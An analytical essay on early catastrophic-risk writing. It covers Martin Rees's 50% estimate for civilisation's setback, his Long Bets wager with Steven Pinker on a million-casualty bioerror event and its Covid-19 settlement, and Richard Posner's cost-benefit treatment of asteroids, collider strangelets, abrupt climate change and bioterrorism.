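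| People with access | Chance of a disaster in 10 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

About 7,000 people would be enough for even odds over a century, although nearly all of them would never hurt anyone. The same calculation shows why Rees worried about error as well as malice. If accidents accounted for nine-tenths of each person's yearly chance, keeping out every malicious person would lower the 63% only to 59%.

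These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If each person's yearly chance were one in 100 million, 10,000 people would produce a risk of only 1% over the century.

Rees doubted that a world with millions of doomsday machines could ever exist, comparing it to a house of cards too tall to build. He thought that, long before then, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Interconnected societies would be more vulnerable to each attack, and media coverage would spread the shock to people far away. Once everyone knew that more attacks were coming and nobody could prevent them, society might gradually "corrode".

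This last step is the least secure. Many countries have come through years of bombing, or terrible epidemics, with their institutions intact. But people can endure a war in the hope that it will end, and no peace treaty could be made with thousands of unconnected strangers.

### The hazards

Rees devoted most of the book to dangers that people create. The discussion of asteroids and other natural hazards takes up ten pages, half the length of the chapter on new forms of terror and error, according to eCampus's table of contents. Rees told Braiker that natural hazards were a baseline, because Romans and Neanderthals faced them as much as we do.

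Biotechnology alarmed Rees most, according to Turney's (2003) review for the Independent, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*. Rees wrote of "bioterror" and "bioerror", biological disasters caused on purpose or by accident, and had bet $1,000 that one of them would kill a million people by 2020. As King recounts, Rees described how members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo went to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus. He worried that a later group might not need to make the trip, because amateurs would be able to build pathogens at home. The cult did not find the virus, which is also evidence that causing a biological disaster is much harder than intending one.

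Nuclear weapons may have mattered more to the 50% than the book's emphasis suggests. Rees thought an all-out exchange had become less likely since the Cold War and a regional nuclear war more likely, and that new superpowers might later face each other in an equally dangerous standoff. He told Braiker that he would give similar odds "even if we just considered the nuclear threat". If the nuclear risk alone were 50%, an independent risk of 20% from everything else would raise the total to 60%. His phrase "no better than" allows for a total above 50%, but the 50% would then not depend on the argument about lone attackers, the most original part of the book.

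Rees discussed environmental dangers, including global warming and the growing demands of a larger population, as well as superintelligent computers, accelerator experiments and grey goo. He considered grey goo very unlikely but thought that even a tiny probability might matter if the disaster could kill everyone. Park put the probability at zero. He pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology that bacteria are already microscopic machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they stop when the local food runs out. This is a good reason to think grey goo would be hard to make, but it doesn't rule out a machine designed to eat things bacteria can't.

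### Research, privacy and space

Joy had wanted humanity to abandon the most dangerous research. Rees discussed whether scientists should withhold some findings and whether to place a moratorium on certain work in genetics and biotechnology, but he told Braiker that slowing science down was probably neither feasible nor desirable. Scientists cannot predict how others will use their discoveries. Even Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from the atomic nucleus as "moonshine" in 1933. Any rules would also have to apply worldwide, and Rees thought they would be very hard to enforce. He admired the physicists who had built the first atomic bombs and then campaigned for arms control, but agreed with Braiker that this was too little, too late.

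Rees nevertheless asked for a "circumspect attitude" to innovations with even a small chance of catastrophe. Park replied that caution can also harm people. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients developed AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse. Science might also one day deflect an asteroid. These examples are a strong case against slowing science in general, but a weaker one against restricting a few particular experiments.

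Rees also considered how much privacy people might give up to let governments catch attackers in time. Turney complained that the book offered little hope beyond a smaller gap between rich and poor and this kind of surveillance, which only police states had imposed before. If 10,000 people each posed the one-in-a-million risk in the example above, surveillance would have to prevent about 99 in every 100 disasters to bring the century's risk down to 1%.

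In the book's last chapter, Rees thought that robots were steadily weakening the practical case for human spaceflight, but he hoped that a few privately funded pioneers might settle on Mars within 50 or 100 years. Life could then spread through the galaxy from such settlements. A settlement that could support itself would be a kind of insurance against extinction, though it would do nothing to save civilisation on Earth. In an interview fifteen years later, Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, Rees still supported the pioneers but called mass emigration to Mars a "dangerous delusion", since nowhere else in the solar system is even as mild as the South Pole.

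### A judgement without a model

Turney called Rees's 50% estimate "pretty much guesswork", but did not find that reassuring. Rees had no model to support the figure. He told Vision that the odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether the next hundred years would bring improvement or catastrophe.

Taken literally, that makes the number close to an admission of ignorance. But ignorance does not automatically mean 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the future might divide it into improvement and catastrophe and give each a half. If they add stagnation as a third possibility, the chance of catastrophe falls to a third. Unlike the roll of a die, the next century has no obviously correct division into outcomes.

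Civilisation's survival since 2003 is only weak evidence against Rees's estimate. A 50% risk spread evenly over the rest of the century comes to about 0.7% a year, which would have given civilisation roughly an 85% chance of lasting until 2026. A 5% risk would have given it about a 99% chance, so survival this far was likely on either estimate. Rees also thought the danger would grow as the technology spread, which makes the early years even less informative.

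### The reviews and Rees's answers

Most reviewers took the book seriously. In his Literary Review piece *Apocalypse Now*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling found "no element of scaremongering" in it. Grayling put humankind's chance of surviving the century at about 50%, but added "at least without one or more major catastrophes", which is closer to what Rees meant.

The retired diplomat Crispin Tickell was less convinced. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell (2003) expected readers to remember earlier prophecies of doom that had come to nothing. He thought environmental problems were getting worse without threatening the survival of civilisation, and had more faith than Rees in human "ingenuity and good sense, at least once the problems are recognised". But he also thought it might take "a catastrophe or two" before anyone took radical action on the environment, and that governments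 had never been weaker. People may recognise a sufficiently large disaster only when it is too late to prevent it, as Bostrom had argued about trial and error.

Tickell's faith in ingenuity is easiest to defend where protection improves along with the threat, as it has with computer viruses, Rees's own comparison. Vandals have released viruses for decades, but security engineers have kept the networks running. In the earlier example, the risk would stay the same if each person became a tenth as dangerous whenever ten times as many people gained access. Biology may be a harder case, because engineers can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and test.

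Rees's first answer to the charge of pessimism was that his critics were "in denial" about how much power individuals and small groups were gaining. This restated his premise without addressing the possibility that defences would improve too. He gave a fuller answer in 2018, when Undark asked him about the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has documented long improvements in health, literacy and life expectancy. Rees accepted these gains and agreed that for most people there had never been a better time to be alive. But he thought they gave little reassurance about new threats from biology and computing. Each of these threats was improbable and had not happened yet, but he said that "even once will be too often". He also doubted that our institutions were morally better than those of the past, because the gap between how well people could live and how they actually lived had never been wider.

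Nearly ten years after the book, io9 asked Rees whether he had changed his mind about the odds. "It's about the same", he replied, explaining again that he meant something that would significantly set back civilisation. In the Undark interview he gave no number, but he thought extinction "most unlikely" and said that humanity would have a "bumpy ride" and would be lucky to avoid "major setbacks". This may be a weaker claim than the original, since a civilisation can survive a major setback. He told Beshara Magazine in 2020 that the Covid-19 pandemic had been a wake-up call, and that governments should prepare for disasters that have not happened before. The pandemic killed millions of people but was much less severe than the kind of collapse he had given even odds.

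## Rees's wager on a biological disaster with a million casualties

Rees's 50% estimate was hard to test because nobody had defined exactly what would count as the end of civilisation, but his bet on a biological disaster specified a number of casualties and a deadline. He offered it in 2002, the year before the book came out, on Long Bets, a website that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly had just founded to hold people accountable for their predictions. Anyone who doubts a prediction on the site can challenge its author, and the money staked goes to the winner's chosen charity.

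### The offer and its terms

Rees made the original prediction in *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), a feature in Wired magazine. He predicted that bioterror or bioerror would lead to a million casualties in a single event by 2020. He offered to stake $1,000 and named the King's College Chapel Foundation as his charity, but he had no opponent yet. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400, according to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay the two men wrote together for the New Statesman. By then the prediction also required the casualties to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

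Other accounts give different details. Ostertag's *Better Long* (2020) dates the prediction to 2017 and the deadline to 3 December, apparently a mistake for the 31st. The bet's heading on Long Bets, which appears in a bibliography by Gwern, gives its dates as 2017 to 2020, so readers can easily miss the fifteen years before that when the offer stood open. Long Bets requires each side to put up the same amount, at least $200, as Gwern explained in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The $400 stake may therefore be the combined sum, though some later reports treated all of it as Rees's potential loss.

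Both sides also have to accept even odds, so a bettor who wants to come out ahead should take the bet only if they think they will probably win. Rees said "I hope I lose", but he expected to win, according to the South China Morning Post's *Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*. Pinker got much better terms by waiting. If the chance of such a disaster between May 2002 and the end of 2020 was 50%, and the risk was the same every year, the chance of one in the last four years was about 14%. The bet would still have been fair only if the danger had grown very quickly.

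Rees defined bioerror as something with "the same effect as a terror attack" that "rises from inadvertence rather than evil intent". Under the bet's terms, the casualty count would be the highest figure from the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control or a third body identified only as "BPHS". The count should "ideally" include "victims requiring hospitalization" as well as the dead, but leave out indirect deaths, presumably such as a fatal heart attack that went untreated because the hospitals were full. The terms also allowed the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, to fall back on the health agencies' own criteria. The South China Morning Post described the bet as one on a million deaths, which would have been considerably harder for Rees to win.

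### The two arguments

On the Long Bets page, Rees put a date on the argument he later made in the book. He predicted that by 2020, thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He expected governments to enforce any regulation about as well as they enforce the drug laws. In the joint essay, he compared the danger to financial markets, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains.

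Pinker replied that people overestimate the risk of disasters they can easily imagine. He added that they regard pessimists as "serious and responsible" and optimists as complacent, so prophecies of doom find a ready audience, though nearly all turn out to be false. He counted only two successful biological attacks: a cult had made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and letters containing anthrax had killed five. An anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons programme had killed 66. He also argued that few people want to cause senseless destruction, that even fewer of them have the knowledge and discipline to make a disease, and that complicated plots tend to go wrong.

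The record favours Pinker, since a disaster that met Rees's threshold would have to be more than 1,300 times as large as the cult's attack. But Pinker accepted that pandemics have a "thick tail", so events far larger than any in a short record are unlikely but not astronomically so. This makes the largest past case a poor guide to how large a future one could be.

Pinker's arguments also work much better against terror than against error. Even if very few people want to cause a disaster, somebody can cause one by mistake. Things tend to go wrong, which protects us from elaborate plots but also causes accidents. Rees and Pinker themselves mentioned a 2007 leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey that caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock. They wrote that many hundreds of laboratories around the world were studying and modifying dangerous pathogens.

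### Covid-19 and the terms of the bet

Covid-19 easily passed the wager's threshold of a million casualties. The science writer Matt Ridley, who is a friend of both men and believes the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, gave the figures in *Wuhan wager* (The Spectator, 2024). The disease had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020, and another 1.4 million by December. Deaths in the second half of 2020 alone therefore passed the threshold, even without counting people who were hospitalised and survived.

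The timing fits too. The deadline could be read as applying to either the outbreak or the six months in which the casualties occurred, but both began before the end of 2020.

It is less obvious that a pandemic is "a single event", since it consists of millions of infections in different countries over many months. But any contagious disease does its damage this way, and the bet would make little sense if each country's outbreak were a separate event. Neither man raised this as an objection. Pinker (2024) recalled in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, that they quickly agreed a laboratory origin would mean Rees had won.

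The outcome of the bet now depends on where the virus came from. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. Pinker wins if the virus passed to people from an infected animal at a market, and Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory.

Even a full account of the first infection might not have settled the bet, because "inadvertence" is a vague word. For example, a scientist could catch the virus from a bat while collecting samples in the wild, or later from a stored sample. The rules of *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*, a play-money prediction market, exclude the first case and include the second, but Rees's definition does not distinguish between them. Taken literally, it might even cover a trader who carelessly sold an infected animal, though neither Rees nor Pinker read it that way. An accident could also involve a natural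 virus rather than an engineered one, since either can escape.

### What is known about the origin

By early 2025, the CIA had joined the Energy Department in considering a laboratory leak the most likely origin of the virus, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Both expressed "low confidence" in this conclusion, a term that intelligence agencies use when their information is thin or unreliable. According to the same report, scientists thought it most likely that the virus had circulated in bats, infected another species and then reached people who handled or butchered those animals at a market in Wuhan.

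The disagreement continued in 2026. In August, Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid-19, told CNN that he had changed his mind and now thought a laboratory leak was the most likely origin, as Turley (2026) reported in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*. This was his own opinion, not an official finding. In a draft from the same month, Weissman (2026) disputed a well-known study that had traced the first human infections to the market, and argued that they had happened earlier and somewhere else. Even if Weissman is right, that does not show that they happened in a laboratory.

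The professional forecasters at the company Good Judgment, called "superforecasters" for their unusually good records of prediction, lean the other way. Good Judgment (2024) reported that they had become less confident in a natural origin after a client questioned them and asked them to respond to several studies and articles. But according to *Open Thread 446*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they still favoured a natural origin in August 2026, by about the same margin as two years earlier.

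None of this comes close to proof. An accident is a serious possibility, but the people who have studied the question still disagree about whether it is more likely than a natural origin. Some decisions do not have to wait for the answer. Ridley argued for an accident in a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health in March 2026. The speaker who introduced him said that a natural origin would call for better surveillance of animal diseases and an accident for a close look at laboratory safety, and added, according to the transcript, that "we probably should just do both".

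Proof of an accident would also support only part of Rees's argument, although Ridley thought that Covid-19 was "exactly what he predicted". An accident at the institute in Wuhan would show that bioerror can kill millions. But Rees had stressed the danger from individuals, and the institute was a specialised laboratory with professional staff, so an accident there would reveal very little about what amateurs can do.

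### How Rees and Pinker settled the bet

The bet came due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then believed that the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed at once, by email, that they could not rule out a lab leak and should wait for better evidence. In June they wrote that the bet "may never be settled". Around that time, Long Bets still featured it at the top of its website, as UnHerd noted.

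In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a new rule. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. The list included the World Health Organization and the national agencies of the United States, China, Japan and Germany. Pinker wrote in his letter that they had taken the criterion and the deadline from a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, because their own terms were "too-vague-to-settle".

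Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) matches that description. It resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the new rule. The CIA's assessment became public a few weeks after the deadline, but an earlier release would not have helped Rees because the list included no intelligence agencies.

By then neither man thought the result matched the likely facts. Shortly before the deadline, Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin". Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and wrote in his letter that winning the bet would not resolve the scientific question. Rees hoped nobody would ever find out what had happened in Wuhan, because he feared that identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

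The bet could be settled on time under the new rule because the result depended on what agencies said about the virus's origin rather than on the origin itself. But the agencies had reasons to stay silent whatever the truth was, and silence counted in Pinker's favour. Pinker might well have lost if the rule had required him to find two agencies that endorsed a natural origin, since Ridley expected none of the 11 to commit itself either way.

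### A clear threshold and an unknown cause

*Scientific wagers*, an article in the Long Now Foundation's archive, quotes Kelly, the co-founder of Long Bets, as saying that a wager could move a subject on "if it has enough clarity". The most famous example is the bet that the biologist Paul Ehrlich made with Julian Simon in 1980, on whether the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. Prices fell by almost half and Ehrlich lost, and the bet could be settled without establishing why they fell. Rees's prediction had an equally clear threshold for casualties, but it also required a particular cause. Without that condition, the bet would have been easy to settle but would no longer have tested his claim about biotechnology.

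Relying on an official verdict doesn't always settle a question about a disaster's origin. In May 2021 Metaculus opened *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021), which asked whether any federal body would conclude within about a year that the virus had come from a laboratory in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan. The question resolved as "Ambiguous" that December. *Open Thread 446* describes its writer's own bet on the origin, which was decided by a poll of superforecasters. A poll always produces an answer, but it measures what well-informed people believe, and they could all be wrong.

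Rees and Pinker could also have divided the money according to the probability of each cause. Using Pinker's estimate of 0.6, $240 of a $400 pot would have gone to Rees's charity and $160 to Pinker's. This would have reflected the evidence better than giving everything to one side, though they would still have had to agree on the probability.

Even a definite result would have revealed less about the level of risk than the publicity suggested. As with civilisation's survival since 2003, the absence of a disaster would have been only weak evidence against a high estimate. A disaster would have been stronger evidence for one. If Rees had put the chance of a disaster at 50% and Pinker had put it at 5%, its occurrence would have favoured Rees's figure by ten to one.

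## Posner's Catastrophe (2004): cost-benefit analysis of the worst cases

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees had each estimated how likely a disaster was, but none had worked out how much it would be worth paying to prevent one. Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge who taught at the University of Chicago, tried to do so in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He had helped to found the law-and-economics movement, whose members judge laws by their economic effects and had often used economics to argue against regulation. Posner now used it to argue for more regulation. Rosen (2004) reported in *Risky Business*, a review for Slate, that Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which imagines human extinction, inspired the book.

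Posner divided catastrophes into four groups and chose one main case from each: an asteroid impact for natural disasters, a particle accelerator accident for scientific disasters, abrupt climate change for the unintended results of ordinary economic activity, and bioterrorism for deliberate catastrophes. He dismissed most other dangers, including superintelligent machines, as too small or too distant. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed by the omission of superintelligent machines.

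Posner also dismissed natural pandemics, partly because a germ that kills its hosts too quickly has less chance to spread. He considered even the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people, too small to count as a catastrophe. But in the climate case he counted a permanent 20% loss of economic output. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review for the Journal of Economic Literature, wondered why Posner had included so mild a disaster.

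### Lawyers, politicians and scientists

As Stone (2005) explained in *Anti-Prognostication*, Posner thought his own profession was badly prepared for these risks. Few American lawyers know much science. Cases that depend on it go to generalist judges and randomly chosen jurors, who hear from expert witnesses that each side has hired and coached. In his final chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner suggested that lawyers might even be making a catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much a vigorous response to terrorism would restrict civil liberties.

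Politicians have little reason to act, because the costs of prevention come soon, many of the benefits go to later generations or other countries, and voters rarely push for action. Posner cited a finding that only a third of American adults knew what a molecule was, and he thought false alarms had taught people to ignore warnings. One of his examples was Sagan's 1991 prediction that oil-field fires in the Gulf would have effects like those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which led to crop failures in North America and Europe.

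Scientists understand the dangers better, but they also want their research to continue. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island chose the four people who assessed whether its new collider was safe. Posner pointed out that they stood to gain prestige and better jobs if the project succeeded.

### From expected loss to implied probability

Posner's basic method is to estimate the loss from a disaster in dollars, multiply it by the yearly probability, and compare the result with the yearly cost of prevention. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he applied it to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. If a wave like that kills 250,000 people once a century, that is an average of 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system would be a good investment if it prevented many of those deaths at a moderate cost. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places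 it would cost more than it was worth.

Economists put a price on deaths by looking at what people charge to accept a small risk. If workers want an extra $7,000 to do a job with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, 1,000 of them will together receive an extra $7 million, and on average one will die. The "value of a statistical life" is therefore $7 million, roughly the average that Posner found in studies from rich countries.

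Often nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. In that case Posner worked backwards from what governments already spend:

implied probability = yearly spending on prevention ÷ loss from the disaster

Suppose a government spends $1 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The implied annual probability of the disaster is one in a million, because at those odds the expected loss is also $1 million a year. Anyone who thinks the disaster is much more likely than that has a reason to support more spending, even if they can't give an exact probability.

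### Asteroids

Posner explained the asteroid case in a 2005 talk, which the libertarian magazine Reason covered in *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* He imagined a strike that killed 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. NASA was spending about $3.9 million a year on tracking asteroids, which would equal the expected loss if the probability of such a strike were 1 in 769 million. According to Reason, astronomers put the probability at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 50 million, which would justify spending $30 million to $60 million a year.

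Reason seems to have combined the death toll of one disaster with the odds of another. According to Parson, asteroids ten kilometres wide, which would kill most or all of humanity, strike once every 50 to 100 million years on average. The strike that kills 1.5 billion people involves an asteroid about two kilometres wide. The book uses a British task force's estimate of 1 in 250,000 a year for a strike of that size, which makes the expected loss far greater.

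| Yearly chance of a strike killing 1.5 billion | Expected loss per year | Compared with NASA's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 769 million (implied) | $3.9 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100 million (Reason) | $30 million | 8 times |
| 1 in 50 million (Reason) | $60 million | 15 times |
| 1 in 250,000 (Posner's book) | $12 billion | About 3,000 times |

This does not mean that NASA should have spent $12 billion a year. Parson objected that Posner compared total spending with the total expected loss, when what matters is how much protection the next dollar will buy. There is no reason to spend anything on preventing a disaster that nothing can stop, however bad it would be, or to spend $6 million if $5 million would remove the danger completely.

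Parson put this mathematically. Let *E* be yearly spending, *P* the probability and *L* the loss, and suppose that every 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by *a*%. Spending 1% more costs 0.01 × *E* and reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × *a* × *P* × *L*. Spending more is worthwhile until these are equal, when *E* = *a* × *P* × *L*. Posner's rule gives the right budget only if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of the expected loss.

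The objection hardly matters for asteroids because the gap is so large. Another $3.9 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by one part in 3,000. Better telescopes would not be enough, since somebody would also have to deflect any dangerous asteroid they found, and Parson noted that nobody was working on deflection. Bostrom had warned that each country would wait for the others to pay for this kind of protection. Posner was less worried because he thought a full defence might cost only a few billion dollars over several years, which the United States could afford alone.

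### The Brookhaven collider

For the accelerator case, Posner used the quark-matter scenario that had worried Leslie. Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider smashes gold nuclei together, and the fear was that a collision might produce a lump of quark matter, called a strangelet, that would turn the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Posner added up the costs and benefits of running the machine for ten years, discounting future amounts by 3% a year.

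| Item | Value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Benefits, at $250 million a year | $2.1 billion |
| Construction | $0.6 billion |
| Running costs, at $130 million a year | $1.1 billion |
| Expected loss from a strangelet, at $60 million a year | $0.5 billion |

Posner calculated that the collider's benefits would exceed its costs by $400 million if there were no risk of a strangelet disaster. With that risk included, the costs exceeded the benefits by $100 million, and he concluded that the collider should close, at least temporarily. He put the expected cost of the risk at $60 million a year by multiplying $600 trillion, his price for human extinction, by a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million. If he had used a probability of 1 in 15 million, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

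According to Parson, Posner chose 1 in 10 million as a number between the results of two safety studies. A study from the European laboratory CERN put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million a year. A draft of Brookhaven's own study had a middle estimate of 1 in 5 million, later revised to 1 in 500,000. With Posner's price for extinction, these upper limits give an expected loss of between $1.2 million and $1.2 billion a year, though the true probability could be zero.

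The benefits are no more certain. Posner called his figure of $250 million a year a "wild guess" and suspected that the true figure might be close to zero. Even with no strangelet risk, the collider would barely break even if the benefits were $200 million a year.

Physicists had two main reasons for thinking the machine was safe. First, a strangelet could keep growing only if it was stable and negatively charged, so that it attracted ordinary nuclei, and if it stayed that way as it grew. Most experts thought each of these conditions very unlikely. Second, cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The Moon has no atmosphere, so this partly answers Leslie's doubts about the cosmic rays that hit the Earth.

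The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether Posner's calculations were right, and they unanimously answered "no". One of them, Gary Feldman, said that risk-benefit analysis was useful only if the risk was "non-zero". But an outsider has to allow for the chance that the physicists' theory is mistaken, a problem that researchers took up in earnest in 2008.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent argued that the limits based on cosmic rays were much less reassuring than they looked, and that people should judge them by expected harm. CERN's limit comes to about 1 in 50 million over ten years, which allows for 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. No laboratory would get permission for an ordinary experiment with that many expected deaths.

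The Moon's survival is also imperfect evidence, because some of the disasters physicists had considered would have destroyed the Earth and its observers too. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tried to correct for this observation selection effect in a short 2005 paper in *Nature*, "Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?" They looked at how late the Earth had formed rather than how long it had survived.

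Their argument is easiest to follow for the other accelerator scenario, the collapse of empty space. If such collapses were common, nearly all observers would live early in the history of the universe, on planets that formed before a collapse reached them. We would then be very unlikely to find ourselves on a planet as late as Earth, which formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, when many other rocky planets were already old. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once every billion years.

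This limit applies to colliders only to the extent that cosmic rays cause the same collisions in nature. But if the collider's risk were 1 in a billion a year, Posner's expected loss would fall from $60 million a year to $600,000, and the collider would easily pass his test.

### Climate change and bioterrorism

Posner thought people could adapt to gradual warming, or that cheaper technology would eventually deal with it. He worried about a sudden change, perhaps after melting permafrost released large amounts of methane. He estimated the loss to the United States at about $67 trillion and current spending at $1.7 billion a year. The book and the talk gave the implied probability as 1 in 388,000, but Parson found an arithmetic error, and the correct figure is 1 in 39,000.

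Parson then added spending on energy technology, which Posner had left out, and moved the disaster a few decades into the future. That raised the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1% a century. Parson thought the real probability was between 0.1% and several per cent a century. The United States might therefore already have been spending about the right amount by Posner's test.

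Posner imagined a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million, or $700 trillion in total, and added $300 trillion for other harm. The government was spending $2 billion a year on defence against such attacks, which would equal the expected loss if the yearly probability of an attack were 1 in 500,000. Posner said the real probability was much higher but gave no figure.

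The magazine *Reason* replied that Posner had counted too little of the spending, because intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary medical research also protect people from a plague. It guessed that including these would have put the implied probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The objection is fair, but the guess is much too high. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, it would require $100 billion to $1 trillion of spending on protection a year, and most military and medical spending would exist without any threat of bioterrorism.

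### What Posner wanted governments to do

Posner's proposals included a federal board to review dangerous research projects before they went ahead, and a court for scientific disputes, with scientifically trained judges and no juries. He also wanted law students to learn some science. He supported a tax on greenhouse gas emissions, which he expected to change people's behaviour only slightly at first but to give companies a strong reason to develop cleaner technology. He proposed a new international environmental agency under the United Nations to get countries to cooperate, and another agency to set and enforce security standards for laboratories that could make biological weapons.

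His ideas about terrorism caused the most alarm. He described civil liberties as a balance between liberty and security, "with neither entitled to priority", and thought people might have to get used to far more surveillance. He was willing to consider torture and punishing terrorists' families. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) also listed restrictions on what foreign students could study, though according to Stone, Posner thought the existing limits on their access to the deadliest germs were enough.

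Posner argued that civil libertarians had reason to want stronger precautions, because a catastrophic attack would lead to much harsher restrictions than any he proposed. Parson found this persuasive. But Posner, who had assigned a monetary value to the human race, assigned none to the liberties people would lose. Parson also complained that he ignored how little the advocates of security had done to earn the public's trust.

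### The critics

Parson accepted that all four risks were real and neglected, and that there was a good case for doing more about each. His main criticism was that Posner's general method did not establish that case. Posner defended the emissions tax with a simple model of how markets respond to prices, and ignored existing estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. For bioterrorism, he gave up on calculation. Parson thought Posner's conclusions rested on separate, improvised arguments for each risk.

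Parson thought cost-benefit analysis could work well for asteroids and climate change, where the aim is to buy safety at a reasonable price. The collider and bioterrorism were different, because they forced people to choose what kind of society they wanted. The only obvious way to remove the strangelet risk was to stop or restrict the research, so people had to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of knowledge. This seems right, though the calculations did make people ask what the collider was for.

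The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked a simpler question in *Thinking about the indeterminate*: if nobody knows how big these risks are, how can anyone know that we are doing too little about them? Implied probability is a partial answer, because one can be sure that a risk is above a very low threshold without knowing its size. That is enough for asteroids but not for bioterrorism, where the threshold changes by a factor of 50 or more depending on what one counts as prevention.

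Reviewers in the general press had similar doubts. Graham Allison, in the Washington Post, complained of "heroic but arbitrary assumptions", according to the extracts in Complete Review's *Catastrophe*. In the New York Times, the philosopher Peter Singer thought the recommendations seemed "calculated to parcel out irritation to everyone", but urged readers to take the book's message seriously. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quoted a more hostile review, which called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" and argued that only political negotiation could settle disagreements about risk.

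Libertarians objected to the power Posner wanted to give governments. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) pointed out that the US government owned the Brookhaven collider, so the simplest way to remove the danger was to stop funding the collider. The review claimed that governments had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century, many more than any of Posner's four disasters had. This is a serious argument against mass surveillance. The review is much weaker on asteroids, where it offered the hope that private donors would organise a defence but didn't explain why they would not wait for one another to pay.

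Jonathan Wiener (2005), a law professor at Duke, made the more general point that preventing one catastrophe can cause another. An attempt to destroy an asteroid might break it into many pieces that still hit the Earth, and a war to disarm terrorists might create more of them. Wiener did not see this as a reason to do nothing, but he thought a proper analysis had to include such dangers, which Posner mentioned only briefly.

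Posner's approach of judging each catastrophe separately also has a problem. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that even if each of several disasters is worth paying to prevent, preventing them all may not be. Every large payment leaves people poorer, which makes the next one harder to justify. The effect is small for a few million dollars spent on telescopes, but it could be large for climate policy.

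### The price of extinction

Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion by valuing 12 billion lives at $50,000 each. He counted the six billion people then alive and added another six billion to represent all future generations. He valued each life so low because people seem willing to pay almost nothing to avoid risks smaller than one in a million.

Parson rejected this reasoning. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but that does not mean they value their lives less. Someone who would pay $7,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and $7 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance, values their life at $7 million in both cases. Posner's discount also has the absurd result that the asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity costs $3 quadrillion, because its probability is above one in a million, while the one that kills everybody costs only a fifth as much.

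Posner knew that the price was low. Wiener explained that Posner wanted to show that precautions were worthwhile even on assumptions that counted against them. At $7 million each, the six billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion, 70 times Posner's figure. The higher value strengthens the case for asteroid defence, but it also changes the result for the collider. Even at CERN's limit of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss would be $84 million a year, enough to wipe out the collider's net benefits.

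The result depends even more on how future people are valued. Posner doubled the population to account for them, and admitted that it was unclear how much we should care about distant descendants. If he had used Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion people yet to come, at the same $50,000 each, the loss would have been about 40,000 times larger. Under CERN's limit, the expected loss could then be as high as $50 billion a year, 200 times what Posner thought the collider was worth. Wiener noted that if extinction were infinitely bad, any scenario with the slightest chance of causing it would have an infinite expected loss. Cost-benefit analysis could not then rank one such scenario above another.

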